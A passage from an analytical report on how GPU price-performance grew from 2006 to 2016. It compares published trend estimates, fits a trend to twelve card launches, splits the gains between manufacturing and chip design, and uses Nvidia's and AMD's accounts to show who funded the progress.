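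The source of the prices may matter more. The main street-price series, which uses Passmark data, gives a tenfold improvement in about 17 years when it runs to 2020, or growth of 15% a year. The larger set of prices from comparison sites, which AI Impacts considered untrustworthy, gives about 12 years, or 21% a year. The two sets combined give about 16 years.

AI Impacts' confidence interval for the Passmark series is much narrower, at 16.3 to 18.1 years for a tenfold improvement, or roughly 14% to 15% growth a year. The interval comes from resampling the data, so it doesn't account for the chance that the whole series is unrepresentative. The series has one observation for every ten days, but the same card was presumably often the cheapest for many periods in a row, so the series has fewer independent observations than data points.

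For the baseline, the street-price rate is best treated as a warning that launch prices may overstate growth after 2011.

### Windows that run past 2016

Most of the estimates include several years after 2016. The effect of those years on the estimated growth rate depends on how fast price-performance grew in them and how much weight they get in the fit.

Suppose cards are spread evenly over the 15 years from 2006 to 2021, and the growth rate changes once, at the end of 2016's data, ten years in. The slope of the fitted line is then about 74% of the slope before the change plus 26% of the slope after it. (The first ten years get more than two-thirds of the weight because they include the middle of the window, where a change in slope tilts the line most.) For Epoch AI's fit of 32%:

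- If growth after 2016 was 30%, growth before it was about 33%.
- If growth after 2016 was 20%, growth before it was about 37%.

Because Epoch AI's estimate includes later years, it may somewhat understate growth from 2006 to 2016, but those years are unlikely to have changed it by more than about five percentage points.

AI Impacts' launch-price estimate has a clearer problem, which is that its cheapest card per FLOP/s came out in 2017 and nothing had beaten it by early 2020. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of around 750 people who could find a better card, and nobody claimed the money. If price-performance grew steadily until the start of 2017 and then stayed flat, a fitted rate of 20% would imply a rate of about 24% before 2017.

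However, AI Impacts found a similar flat period between early 2009 and 2011, inside the baseline period, so the one after 2017 wasn't unique. New process nodes and price wars come at irregular intervals, and a window that begins or ends in one of these pauses will give a misleading rate.

### The objection to the cards from before 2008

Readers of Epoch AI's analysis pointed out that its graph seemed to rise much more steeply before 2008 than afterward. One reader suggested fitting the later cards separately and guessed by eye that their doubling time would be over four years, or less than 19% growth a year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts Epoch AI's trend at about 26% a year, matching the best-value estimate, but gives about 20% as more realistic after excluding the "unsustained rapid progress prior to 2008".

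Sparse data from the early years can make growth look faster than it was. If a dataset has only a few cards from 2006 and 2007, the best of them is probably worse than the best card on sale at the time, so the series starts too low. AI Impacts had this problem with its launch prices. It left out its first point, from 2007, because it doubted that the card was the cheapest available, and it attributed the apparent steep fall in prices before late 2007 to a lack of data.

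But missing cards can't be the whole explanation. In May 2007 AMD's top card, the Radeon HD 2900 XT, gave 1.2 gigaflops per dollar at its launch price. Thirteen months later the HD 4870 gave 4.0. AMD sold both cards at these prices, and AI demand didn't drive the sales of either.

The jump belongs in an account of how much price-performance improved between 2006 and 2016. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen after a halt in AI orders, because a one-off jump at the start of a series is weak evidence of the rate that can last. An analyst should fit the trend with and without the jump and lean toward the lower result for projections.

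### Two comparisons of individual cards

The starting point can have a large effect on the estimated growth rate, as comparisons between pairs of cards show. From the GeForce 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080, both priced at $599, peak speed rose from 345.6 to 8,873 gigaflops, a factor of 25.7 in nine and a half years. This is the 40% annual growth given earlier.

The other pair is from AMD. The HD 4870 of June 2008 cost $299 and had a peak of 1,200 gigaflops, or 4.0 per dollar. The RX 480 of June 2016 cost $239 and had a peak of 5,834 gigaflops, or 24.4 per dollar. Price-performance grew 6.1-fold in eight years, or 25% a year.

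It would be a mistake to conclude that Nvidia improved its chips much faster than AMD did. Swapping the endpoints shows that the starting card makes most of the difference:

| Starting card | Growth to the GTX 1080 | Growth to the RX 480 |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | 40% | 47% |
| Radeon HD 4870, 2008 | 18% | 25% |

The choice of starting card changes the estimated growth rate by about 22 percentage points, compared with about seven for the final card. The 8800 GTX was an expensive flagship, while the HD 4870 was cheap enough to force Nvidia to cut prices within weeks. The best price-performance among these cards rose sevenfold in less than 20 months.

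Two cheaper AMD cards, which both launched at $199, provide a check. The Radeon HD 4850 offered 1,000 gigaflops in June 2008, and the later card was a version of the RX 480 with less memory. Price-performance also grew 25% a year between them, so the estimate isn't the result of one odd price, though this doesn't prove that 25% is right for the whole market.

The AMD comparison may understate growth because AMD's chips from 2007 to 2010 arranged their arithmetic units in groups of five, and a program reached peak speed only when it had five independent operations ready for each group. AMD dropped this kind of design in its new chips of 2012. If programs could typically use four of every five units on the HD 4870 but all of the RX 480, usable speed would have grown 29% a year instead of 25%. Nvidia's older cards had no equivalent problem once the extra multiplication is left out of the count.

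### A fit to twelve launches

A small fit can show which of these choices matter. The twelve cards below are each maker's fastest single-chip gaming cards at the launch of six generations between 2006 and 2016. Speeds are peak FP32 rates, counting two operations per clock cycle and using the boost clock where there is one. Prices are launch prices in dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Card | Launch | Price | Peak gigaflops | Gigaflops per dollar | Natural logarithm |
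|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | $599 | 346 | 0.58 | −0.55 |
| Radeon HD 2900 XT | May 2007 | $399 | 475 | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | June 2008 | $649 | 622 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Radeon HD 4870 | June 2008 | $299 | 1,200 | 4.01 | 1.39 |
| Radeon HD 5870 | September 2009 | $379 | 2,720 | 7.18 | 1.97 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | March 2010 | $499 | 1,345 | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| Radeon HD 7970 | January 2012 | $549 | 3,789 | 6.90 | 1.93 |
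| GeForce GTX 680 | March 2012 | $499 | 3,250 | 6.51 | 1.87 |
| Radeon R9 290X | October 2013 | $549 | 5,632 | 10.26 | 2.33 |
| GeForce GTX 980 | September 2014 | $549 | 4,981 | 9.07 | 2.21 |
| GeForce GTX 1080 | May 2016 | $599 | 8,873 | 14.81 | 2.70 |
| Radeon RX 480 | June 2016 | $239 | 5,834 | 24.41 | 3.20 |

(The GTX 680 does better here than in the earlier comparison of FP32 and FP64 because this table uses its boost clock and a less rounded speed.)

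The average release date is about 2011.4. Putting the dates and logarithms into the formula gives

β = 38.9 ÷ 127.1 = 0.306

and *e*^0.306 − 1 is growth of 36% a year. The fitted line rises from 1.1 gigaflops per dollar in November 2006 to about 21 in mid-2016. Individual cards are often a long way from it, typically by a factor of about 1.7. The HD 4870 had more than twice the price-performance on the line, and the GTX 280 had about half.

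The 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 51% because there are only twelve cards and they scatter widely. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, since it treats the cards as independent draws from one trend, but Nvidia and AMD set their prices in response to each other. Epoch AI's interval, from 29% to 36%, is much narrower because the oddities of individual cards largely average out over 470 of them. A larger dataset wouldn't average out a mistake that affects all the early cards in the same way.

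Changing the selection gives these rates:

| Cards in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 36% |
| All twelve, with the GTX 280 at its reduced price of $499 | 35% |
| Radeon R9 Fury X ($649, June 2015) in place of the RX 480 | 34% |
| Only the ten cards from June 2008 on | 29% |
| The six Nvidia cards | 41% |
| The five Nvidia cards from 2008 on | 38% |
| The six AMD cards | 31% |
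| The five AMD cards from 2008 on | 22% |

The estimated growth rate changes little with the 2008 price cut or the choice of AMD card at the end of the series. AMD's new card in 2016 was mid-priced, which might have inflated the rate, but replacing it with the Fury X, AMD's expensive 2015 flagship, lowers the rate by only two percentage points.

The early cards affect the estimate far more. Leaving out the two cards from before 2008 lowers the growth rate by seven percentage points, close to the six-point adjustment in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. AMD's cards cause most of this sensitivity. AMD's price-performance more than tripled between the HD 2900 XT and the HD 4870, but its flagship gave slightly fewer gigaflops per dollar in January 2012 than in September 2009. Nvidia's price-performance started lower and improved more evenly.

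That helps explain why the best-value rate depends so much on the time window. AMD had most of the best deals in this list, so a best-value series mostly follows AMD's jump in 2008 and its slower progress afterward. A series of average cards also reflects Nvidia gradually catching up.

### A defensible range for the decade

A reasonable range for growth in GPU price-performance from 2006 to 2016 is 20% to 35% a year before adjusting for inflation. The working figure for a typical gaming card is 30% a year, or 32% after adjusting for inflation.

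The working figure is close to both Epoch AI's fit to all cards (32%) and the fit to the ten launches from mid-2008 on (29%). The two fits probably share many cards and prices, so they aren't fully independent, but different errors would affect them. Epoch AI's fit includes the suspicious early cards and five years of later ones. The ten-launch fit excludes both, but its result depends heavily on which cards are in it.

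For the best-value card, 25% is a better working figure. Epoch AI's estimate is 26%, and the AMD comparisons give 25%. AI Impacts' launch-price estimate becomes about 22% after allowing for the flat years from 2017 and removing the inflation adjustment. The lower end of the range, 20%, is roughly the best-value trend without the progress before 2008.

Rates above 35% are possible if the decade is measured from its first cards. The fit to all twelve cards gives 36%, and Nvidia's flagships alone give about 40%. But these rates depend on starting from expensive cards just before a very large improvement in value, so they are poor estimates of a rate that could last. A rate of 15%, based on street prices, may well be right for careful buyers between 2011 and 2016. Applying it to all ten years would mean assuming that price-performance grew no faster from 2006 to 2010, which is hard to reconcile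 with the cards on sale then.

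## Separating better transistors from better chip design

GPU price-performance grew about 30% a year from 2006 to 2016 for two main reasons. Manufacturers made transistors, the switches that make up a chip, smaller and cheaper, and GPU designers got more arithmetic out of each one.

The distinction matters because different customers paid for better transistors and better chip design. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured most of these GPUs, also made phone chips, and Intel was shrinking transistors for PCs. Nvidia and AMD shared the cost of smaller transistors with this much larger industry, but they had to fund GPU design mostly from GPU sales. If AI orders stopped, phone makers would still want better transistors, but GPU design budgets would shrink. The growth in price-performance from 2006 to 2016 would therefore be more likely to continue if more of it came from manufacturing.

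The division isn't exact. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 & 970 Maxwell GPU Reviews* mentions that Nvidia drew on its experience with its Tegra mobile chips when designing the GTX 980. Buyers of phones and tablets therefore also paid for a little of the GPU design.

### Process nodes from 90 nm to 16 nm

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name is a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and at a smaller node more transistors fit in a given area. Gaming cards used these nodes during the baseline period:

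| Node | Example card | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 |
| 80 nm | GeForce 8600 GTS | April 2007 |
| 65 nm | GeForce 8800 GT | October 2007 |
| 55 nm | Radeon HD 4870 | June 2008 |
| 40 nm | Radeon HD 5870 | September 2009 |
| 28 nm | Radeon HD 7970 | January 2012 |
| 16 nm | GeForce GTX 1080 | May 2016 |
| 14 nm | Radeon RX 480 | June 2016 |

Smith (2014) writes in *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 Review* that TSMC used to bring out a new node every two years, and that earlier there were also "half-nodes" in between, such as 80 nm and 55 nm. GPU makers could therefore fit more hardware into a chip of the same size every year or two. This schedule broke down at 28 nm, which remained the best node available for GPUs for about four years.

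Node names exaggerate how much transistors shrank. If the names were real lengths, a 16 nm chip would hold (90 ÷ 16)², or about 32, times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 90 nm chip. TechPowerUp lists 681 million transistors on 484 mm² for the 8800 GTX's chip, and HEXUS's *Improvements Throughout* lists 7.2 billion on 314 mm² for the GTX 1080's. Density therefore rose from 1.4 million to 22.9 million per square millimetre, a factor of only 16. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* says that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but finds that it closely tracks the real dimensions of transistors.

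Transistor density depends mostly on how a chip is manufactured. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun et al., 2019) found that GPUs made by TSMC on the same node had similar densities, whether AMD or Nvidia designed them, so it is reasonable to count higher density as a manufacturing gain.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

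power = number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is, loosely, how much charge a transistor needs in order to switch. Suppose a new node shrinks every length to 0.7 of what it was. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power, and about twice as many fit in the same area. The chip does nearly three times as much work and gets no hotter.

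Around the start of the baseline period, voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak too much current when off. With voltage fixed and the clock unchanged, each transistor in the example uses 0.7 times as much power. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore does twice as much work with 43% more power. If the clock also speeds up by a factor of 1.43, the chip needs twice the power.

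Power became a limit that designers had to work around. Sun and colleagues show the rated power of the top cards rising from about 150 watts to about 300 watts by 2010–2012, then levelling off because coolers could barely remove more heat. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, modelled how much this limit reduces performance. An 800 mm² chip with 5 nm transistors could in principle do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45 nm chip, but only about 300 times as much on 800 watts.

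Sun and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that Dennard scaling generally held until the newest nodes. They credit this partly to design techniques such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. They put power at a steady 1.2 to 1.8 watts per square millimetre for most nodes. That range looks far too high, since it implies that the 8800 GTX needed at least 580 watts, and the card was rated at 155 watts, or 0.32 watts per square millimetre. The figure for the GTX 1080 is 0.57. Dennard scaling would have kept power per area constant, but it nearly doubled between these two cards, which is still a small rise given that transistor density increased 16-fold.

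New transistors also helped. The 16 nm node introduced FinFETs, in which the channel that carries the current stands up as a fin and the gate that controls the current wraps around it. Gamers Nexus explains that this shape reduces leakage.

### The gain from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080

The specifications of the 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080 show where the 25.7-fold gain in peak speed came from:

| | 8800 GTX | GTX 1080 | Ratio |
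|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gigaflops | 346 | 8,873 | 25.7 |
| Transistors | 681 million | 7.2 billion | 10.6 |
| Cores | 128 | 2,560 | 20 |
| Clock speed of the cores | 1,350 MHz | 1,733 MHz | 1.28 |
| Chip area | 484 mm² | 314 mm² | 0.65 |
| Rated power | 155 W | 180 W | 1.16 |
| Gigaflops per mm² | 0.71 | 28.3 | 40 |
| Gigaflops per watt | 2.2 | 49 | 22 |

Peak speed is cores × clock speed × 2, and the number of cores is the number of transistors multiplied by the cores per transistor. Cores rose 20-fold while transistors rose 10.6-fold, so cores per transistor rose by 20 ÷ 10.6, or 1.9. The whole gain is then

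10.6 (transistors) × 1.9 (cores per transistor) × 1.28 (clock speed) ≈ 25.7

Both cards cost $599, so the same factors explain the gain in price-performance. Of its 40% yearly growth, transistors alone would have given 28%, cores per transistor 7% and clock speed 3%. (These rates multiply, so they don't add up to 40.)

Transistors per dollar rose less than transistor density because the GTX 1080 has a smaller chip than the 2006 card. The price of the whole card per square millimetre of chip rose from $1.24 in 2006 to $1.91 in 2016, which reduced a 16-fold gain in density to a 10.6-fold gain in transistors per dollar.

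It is tempting to call the first factor manufacturing and the other two design. The cards in between show why this is only roughly right. The table below uses the figures from Nvidia's white paper on the GTX 680, along with those for the other cards:

| Card | Node | Transistors | Cores | Clock speed of the cores | Peak gigaflops per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX, 2006 | 90 nm | 0.68 billion | 128 | 1,350 MHz | 0.51 |
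| GTX 285, 2009 | 55 nm | 1.4 billion | 240 | 1,476 MHz | 0.51 |
| GTX 580, 2010 | 40 nm | 3.0 billion | 512 | 1,544 MHz | 0.53 |
| GTX 680, 2012 | 28 nm | 3.54 billion | 1,536 | 1,058 MHz | 0.92 |
| GTX 980, 2014 | 28 nm | 5.2 billion | 2,048 | 1,216 MHz | 0.96 |
| GTX 1080, 2016 | 16 nm | 7.2 billion | 2,560 | 1,733 MHz | 1.23 |

For the first four years, peak speed per transistor hardly changed, so nearly all of Nvidia's gains in peak speed came from adding transistors. The GTX 680 then raised peak speed per transistor by 74%.

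This jump came from a change of strategy. Nvidia had been running the cores at about twice the clock speed of the rest of the chip, which let it use fewer cores and make the chip smaller. Nvidia explains that doubling the clock speed requires twice as many steps in the circuit, each running twice as fast, so a unit uses four times the power to do twice the work. Once power mattered more than chip area, Nvidia dropped the fast clock and tripled the number of cores. It also saved some circuitry by having the compiler, which translates programs for the chip, work out in advance when instructions would be ready.

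Part of the gain was only in theoretical peak speed. The GTX 680 could do twice as many multiplications and additions per second as the GTX 580, but it could load and store data only 1.3 times as fast, and it had the same number of schedulers (the units that issue instructions) for three times as many cores. Many programs therefore couldn't keep all the cores busy.

Clock speed also depends on both design and manufacturing. PC Perspective's *A new architecture with GP104* (2016) attributes the GTX 1080's higher clock to both its new process and its new architecture. Jonah Alben, who ran GPU engineering at Nvidia, told Tom's Hardware that his team had worked on the chip's timing to fix paths that would limit the clock. This work raised the boost clock from around 1,325 MHz to 1,733 MHz. Without it, the GTX 1080's cores would have run slightly slower than the 8800 GTX's had ten years earlier.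 But the new transistors probably let the chip run at the higher speed without using too much power.

### Three studies of many chips

Two cards can't show whether the whole market followed the same pattern. Three studies looked at large numbers of chips, and they disagree about what mattered most.

Studies disagree most clearly about clock speed. Sun and colleagues compared trends in the specifications of 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. They conclude that higher clock speed was the most important cause of GPU progress, followed by larger chips and higher power. In their data, clock speed tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. Epoch AI studied 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and left clock speed out of its final model, partly because clock speeds had risen only a little or levelled off, and partly because the data had no clock speed for roughly half the cards.

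The 8800 GTX probably explains much of this. Most of its chip ran at 575 MHz, but its cores ran at 1,350 MHz. TechPowerUp's database lists the lower figure, so it shows the clock tripling between the 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080, although the clock that determines peak FLOP/s rose only 28%. Sun and colleagues used TechPowerUp as a source, so their ranking probably gives clock speed too much credit and the number of cores too little. They also say they consider only base clocks, but the speeds they give for the GTX 980 and GTX 1080 are boost clocks.

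Larger chips and higher power make cards faster, but they improve price-performance less. A larger chip costs more to make, partly because it is more likely to contain a defect. In discussing its own results, Epoch AI argues that bigger GPUs don't offer more FLOP/s per dollar.

Epoch AI's method was more formal. It started with 21 features that might predict peak speed, narrowed them to six and compared models that used different combinations. It settled on two features, the number of cores and the process size:

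log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

This model accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of peak speed. It predicts a gain of 20^0.919 × (90 ÷ 16)^0.397 from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080, which is 15.7 × 2.0, or about 31-fold. This is fairly close to the actual gain of 25.7-fold.

But the model's good predictions don't show what caused performance to improve. Peak FLOP/s is by definition proportional to the number of cores, so core count naturally predicts it well and alone accounts for 94% of the variation. The process-size term probably stands in partly for clock speed, since newer chips usually run faster. More importantly, the number of cores rises both when factories make smaller transistors and when designers use fewer transistors per core. The model can't separate these two effects, and Epoch AI warns against reading the coefficients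 as causes.

According to the paper's appendix, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and the number of transistors every 2.68, so cores per transistor hardly changed across the whole dataset. The 1.9-fold gain in cores per transistor between the 8800 GTX and the GTX 1080 therefore looks specific to Nvidia's top cards, or even to its switch to slower but more numerous cores in 2012. However, the trend in core counts is noisy, because the cards released each year range from cheap ones with few cores to expensive ones with many.

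To separate the effects of better transistors and better design, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to build a model that predicts a chip's speed from its node, its area or number of transistors, its clock speed and its power. They divided the actual improvement between two chips by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the "chip specialization return". If a new chip is three times as fast as an old one, and better transistors should have made it twice as fast, the return is 1.5. A return of 1 means that design added nothing beyond the gains from manufacturing.

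For GPUs, they measured performance by frame rates in 24 popular games instead of peak FLOP/s. In the five tests they show in detail, frame rates rose about four- to sixfold over six years, while the return (the performance gain divided by the gain expected from better transistors alone) ranged from 0.95 to 1.44. In *Crysis 3*, for example, frame rates rose 4.15-fold, slightly less than expected from the transistors alone.

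They also compared whole generations of designs. No single game ran on every card, so they directly compared generations that had at least five games in common and linked the others through generations in between. From 65 nm to 16 nm, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, but the average return from chip design was only 1.0 to 1.6. The GTX 1080's generation had about the same return as the first 65 nm generation. Returns also dropped whenever designers moved to a new node, then recovered as they got used to it.

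These results point to a much smaller role for design than the decomposition above, but clock speed may again explain some of the gap. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model treats a higher clock speed as a physical advantage, so it doesn't count redesigning a chip to run faster as a design improvement. They also took GPU specifications from TechPowerUp. If they used the 8800 GTX's lower clock speed, transistors × clock speed would rise about 32-fold from that card to the GTX 1080. That is more than the 25.7-fold gain in peak speed, so design would appear to have reduced performance. Using the cores' faster clock instead, the product rises 13.6-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.9 for design. The problem would affect only Nvidia's cards from before 2012, because AMD's chips didn't run their cores on a separate, faster clock.

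Keeping the return constant still took design work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that a chip with many more transistors needs new designs and programming methods just to use them as well as the old chip did.

### The years at 28 nm

Between 2012 and 2015, GPU makers had to improve their products without a new process node. TSMC had a 20 nm process by 2014, but only smaller phone chips such as Apple's A8 were using it. Smith expected GPU designs to drive progress "now more than ever". Because GPUs stayed on the same node, the period is a natural experiment in how much chip design can improve them without better transistors.

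The GTX 680 of March 2012 and the GTX 980 of September 2014 are a good comparison because TSMC made both chips at 28 nm and both were Nvidia's top gaming cards of their kind.

| | GTX 680 | GTX 980 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $499 | $549 | 1.10 |
| Chip area | 294 mm² | 398 mm² | 1.35 |
| Transistors | 3.54 billion | 5.2 billion | 1.47 |
| Rated power | 195 W | 165 W | 0.85 |
| Peak gigaflops | 3,250 | 4,981 | 1.53 |
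| Speed in games | 1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Speed in computing tests | 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The last two rows come from Walton (2014), in *Short Bytes*, who averaged results from AnandTech's tests. The games ran at a resolution of 2560 by 1440. Over the two and a half years between the cards, the growth rates were:

| Measure of speed | Growth per year, per dollar | Growth per year, per mm² |
|---|---|---|
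| Peak FLOP/s | 14% | 5% |
| Games | 20% | 11% |
| Computing tests | 35% | 24% |

Real speed grew faster than peak speed because Nvidia focused on keeping the cores busy. Nvidia claimed that each core delivered over 40% more performance than before. It reorganised the schedulers and quadrupled the cache (the small, fast memory on the chip) from 512 kilobytes to 2 megabytes. AnandTech's *Maxwell 2 Architecture* adds that better compression of colour data reduced the need for memory bandwidth by 25%. Peak FLOP/s figures don't reflect any of these changes. Some of the gain, though, came from fixing a weakness of the GTX 680, whose cores were often short of instructions and data, and that kind of gain is hard to repeat.

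The biggest improvement was in power efficiency. According to Walton, the GTX 980 delivered twice the performance per watt of the GTX 680, which is remarkable without a new process node. The rated power figures slightly overstate the gain. AnandTech reports that the GTX 680 had a power target of 170 watts despite its 195-watt rating. Based on that target, the GTX 980 delivered about 1.8 times the performance per watt in games.

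Peak speed grew 14% a year per dollar but only 5% per square millimetre, because Nvidia sold chip area more cheaply in 2014 than in 2012. To see this, price-performance can be split into three parts:

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per transistor × transistors per mm² × mm² per dollar

| Gain in | GTX 680 to GTX 980 (both 28 nm) | GTX 980 to GTX 1080 (28 nm to 16 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per transistor | 1.04 | 1.29 |
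| Transistors per mm² | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| Chip area per dollar | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 1.39 | 1.63 |

Between the two 28 nm cards, cheaper chip area was the largest of the three gains. Factories usually make fewer defective chips as they gain experience with a node, and AnandTech's *Final Words*, the conclusion of its GTX 680 review, predicted room for price cuts as 28 nm production improved. Nvidia cut the price in May 2013, when it put the same chip in the $399 GTX 770 with a slightly higher clock. Peak FLOP/s per dollar rose 28% without a new design. The years at 28 nm therefore weren't a pure test of design, since manufacturing kept getting cheaper even though transistors didn't shrink. Lower profit margins could also have reduced prices, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

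With the move to 16 nm, by contrast, buyers paid 38% more for each square millimetre of chip, but speed per square millimetre rose 2.3-fold in under two years. Price-performance therefore grew 34% a year, well over twice as fast as between the 28 nm cards.

The result for 28 nm also depends on which cards are compared. The GTX 970, which used a cut-down version of the GTX 980's chip, cost $329 and had a peak of 3,920 gigaflops. Price-performance grew 27% a year from the GTX 680 to the GTX 970. For AMD's top cards, it grew 25% a year from January 2012 to October 2013. The lack of a new node therefore barely slowed growth for some cards, at least for a couple of years, though the GTX 970 was an unusually good deal.

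### How much of the growth to credit to design

The evidence gives these rough rates for design alone:

| Evidence | Growth per year from design |
|---|---|
| Peak speed per transistor, 8800 GTX to GTX 1080 | 10% |
| Peak speed per mm², GTX 680 to GTX 980 | 5% |
| Speed in games per mm², GTX 680 to GTX 980 | 11% |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff's returns, 65 nm to 16 nm | 0% to 6% |

The first row is probably too high, because it counts the whole rise in clock speed as a design gain. The rows for the GTX 680 and GTX 980 come from a time when Nvidia had no new node and a strong incentive to improve its designs. The lowest of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's returns may be too low because of how they treat clock speed. A range of 5% to 10% a year seems fair, with the lower half more likely for peak FLOP/s.

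If total growth was 30% a year, cheaper transistors account for the rest, about 18% to 24% a year (1.30 ÷ 1.10 to 1.30 ÷ 1.05). That is roughly 60% to 80% of the growth. These rates include changes in what Nvidia and AMD charged for a given area of chip, so they describe what buyers got for their money, not factory costs.

Based on this split, the baseline would fall from 30% to about 18% to 24% a year if design gains stopped but transistors kept getting cheaper at the old rate. If transistors stopped getting cheaper instead, it would fall to 5% to 10%, and even that might not last. In a post for SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that design gains are "non-recurring" because there are only so many good ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a given job. For example, Nvidia improved its design when it stopped running its cores at double speed,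 but it could make that change only once.

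## Finding out who paid for the progress

GPU buyers paid for most of the chip design behind the price-performance gains from 2006 to 2016, while a much larger group of customers shared the cost of the factories. Company accounts show roughly how much came from each group.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2007 is mostly calendar 2006 and fiscal 2017 is mostly calendar 2016. Fiscal 2007 to 2017 therefore covers the baseline period almost exactly. Matching fiscal 2010 sales to the cards of calendar 2010 would compare demand with products that mostly came out a year later.

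### Nvidia's customers

Nvidia divided its early sales into four businesses. Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008) and Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), the yearly reports it files with the US stock market regulator, give these revenues in millions of dollars:

| Business | Fiscal 2007 | Fiscal 2008 | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for PCs (GeForce) | 1,710 | 2,520 | 1,910 | 1,760 |
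| Professional graphics, including Tesla | 455 | 588 | 693 | 510 |
| Chipsets for PC motherboards | 662 | 710 | 656 | 872 |
| Phones, consoles and other devices | 233 | 251 | 136 | 164 |
| Total | 3,069 | 4,098 | 3,425 | 3,326 |

GeForce chips brought in 53% to 61% of revenue. PC makers put some of these chips in ordinary desktops and laptops, whose owners might use them mostly for video and photos, so "consumers" is a safer description of the buyers than "gamers".

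Nvidia didn't report sales to laboratories separately. It counted its Tesla cards for scientific computing as part of professional graphics, along with the Quadro cards that engineers and film studios used. Professional graphics brought in 15% of revenue in fiscal 2010, and Quadro cards were a large part of it, so scientific computing must have brought in well under that.

Nvidia's later accounts list data centre revenue separately. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* gives $97 million for data centres in the quarter to January 2016, or 7% of revenue, against $810 million for gaming. A year later, after the first large AI purchases, data centre revenue had reached $296 million, or 14%. For all of fiscal 2017, Nvidia's *2017 Annual Review* (2017) reports $4.1 billion from gaming and $830 million from data centres. AI orders were therefore growing quickly at the end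 of the baseline period, but they were too small and too late to have paid for much of its progress.

### Research spending and profit margins

The gross margin has to cover research and development, which is the cost of designing chips and writing the software for them.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research spending | Research as share of revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
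| 2007 | $3.07 billion | $554 million | 18% | 42.4% | $453 million |
| 2008 | $4.10 billion | $692 million | 17% | 45.6% | $836 million |
| 2009 | $3.42 billion | $856 million | 25% | 34.3% | −$71 million |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | $909 million | 27% | 35.4% | −$99 million |
| 2015 | $4.68 billion | $1,360 million | 29% | 55.5% | $759 million |
| 2016 | $5.01 billion | $1,331 million | 27% | 56.1% | $747 million |
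| 2017 | $6.91 billion | $1,463 million | 21% | 58.8% | $1,934 million |

In the four years missing from the table, Nvidia's annual revenue stayed between $3.5 billion and $4.3 billion. If research spending rose steadily in those years, the company spent between $11 billion and $12 billion on research over the whole period. At the start of 2010, 3,940 of its 5,706 employees worked in research.

Nvidia's research spending is an upper limit on what it spent designing GPUs, because the total includes work on Tegra, a chip for phones, tablets and cars, and the accounts don't separate the two. The rise in research spending from fiscal 2006 to 2007 also looks bigger than it was, because $64 million of it came from a new accounting rule for employees' stock options.

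Gross margin rose by 16 percentage points between fiscal 2007 and 2017, so buyers didn't get the full benefit of falling costs. A little of the rise came from Intel, which had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over six years for the use of Nvidia's patents. Those payments cost Nvidia almost nothing to earn. Without them, the fiscal 2017 margin would have been about 57%, and goods that had cost Nvidia 58 cents per dollar of sales in fiscal 2007 would have cost it 43 cents. If gaming cards followed this company-wide average, then

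58 ÷ 43 ≈ 1.35, or about 3% a year over ten years

Price-performance that grew 30% a year for buyers would then have grown about 34% a year measured against Nvidia's costs. This figure is rough because Nvidia was also selling a larger share of expensive products by 2017, and those usually have higher margins.

### AMD and the number of cards sold

AMD entered the graphics business in 2006 by buying ATI. Its graphics division had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2009 and $1.7 billion in 2010, roughly a third to a half of Nvidia's total. From 2014 on, AMD reported revenue from graphics cards and PC processors together, so its accounts don't show graphics revenue separately for the whole decade.

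AMD's research spending fell from about $1.8 billion in 2007 to $1.0 billion in 2016, while Nvidia's rose, and AMD's budget had to cover processors as well as graphics. Part of the drop came from transferring its factories to a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. AMD's gross margin was also under 30% in 2015 and 2016, about half of Nvidia's, so it had much less left from each dollar of sales to spend on design.

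The number of desktop graphics cards sold also fell, from a peak of about 114 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million a year by the mid-2010s, according to Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market. Many people had switched to laptops, and processors with built-in graphics had replaced the cheapest cards. Engadget's *NVIDIA posts Q4 2013 earnings* (2013) noted that Nvidia's GPU division took in $3.2 billion that fiscal year "despite a sagging PC market".

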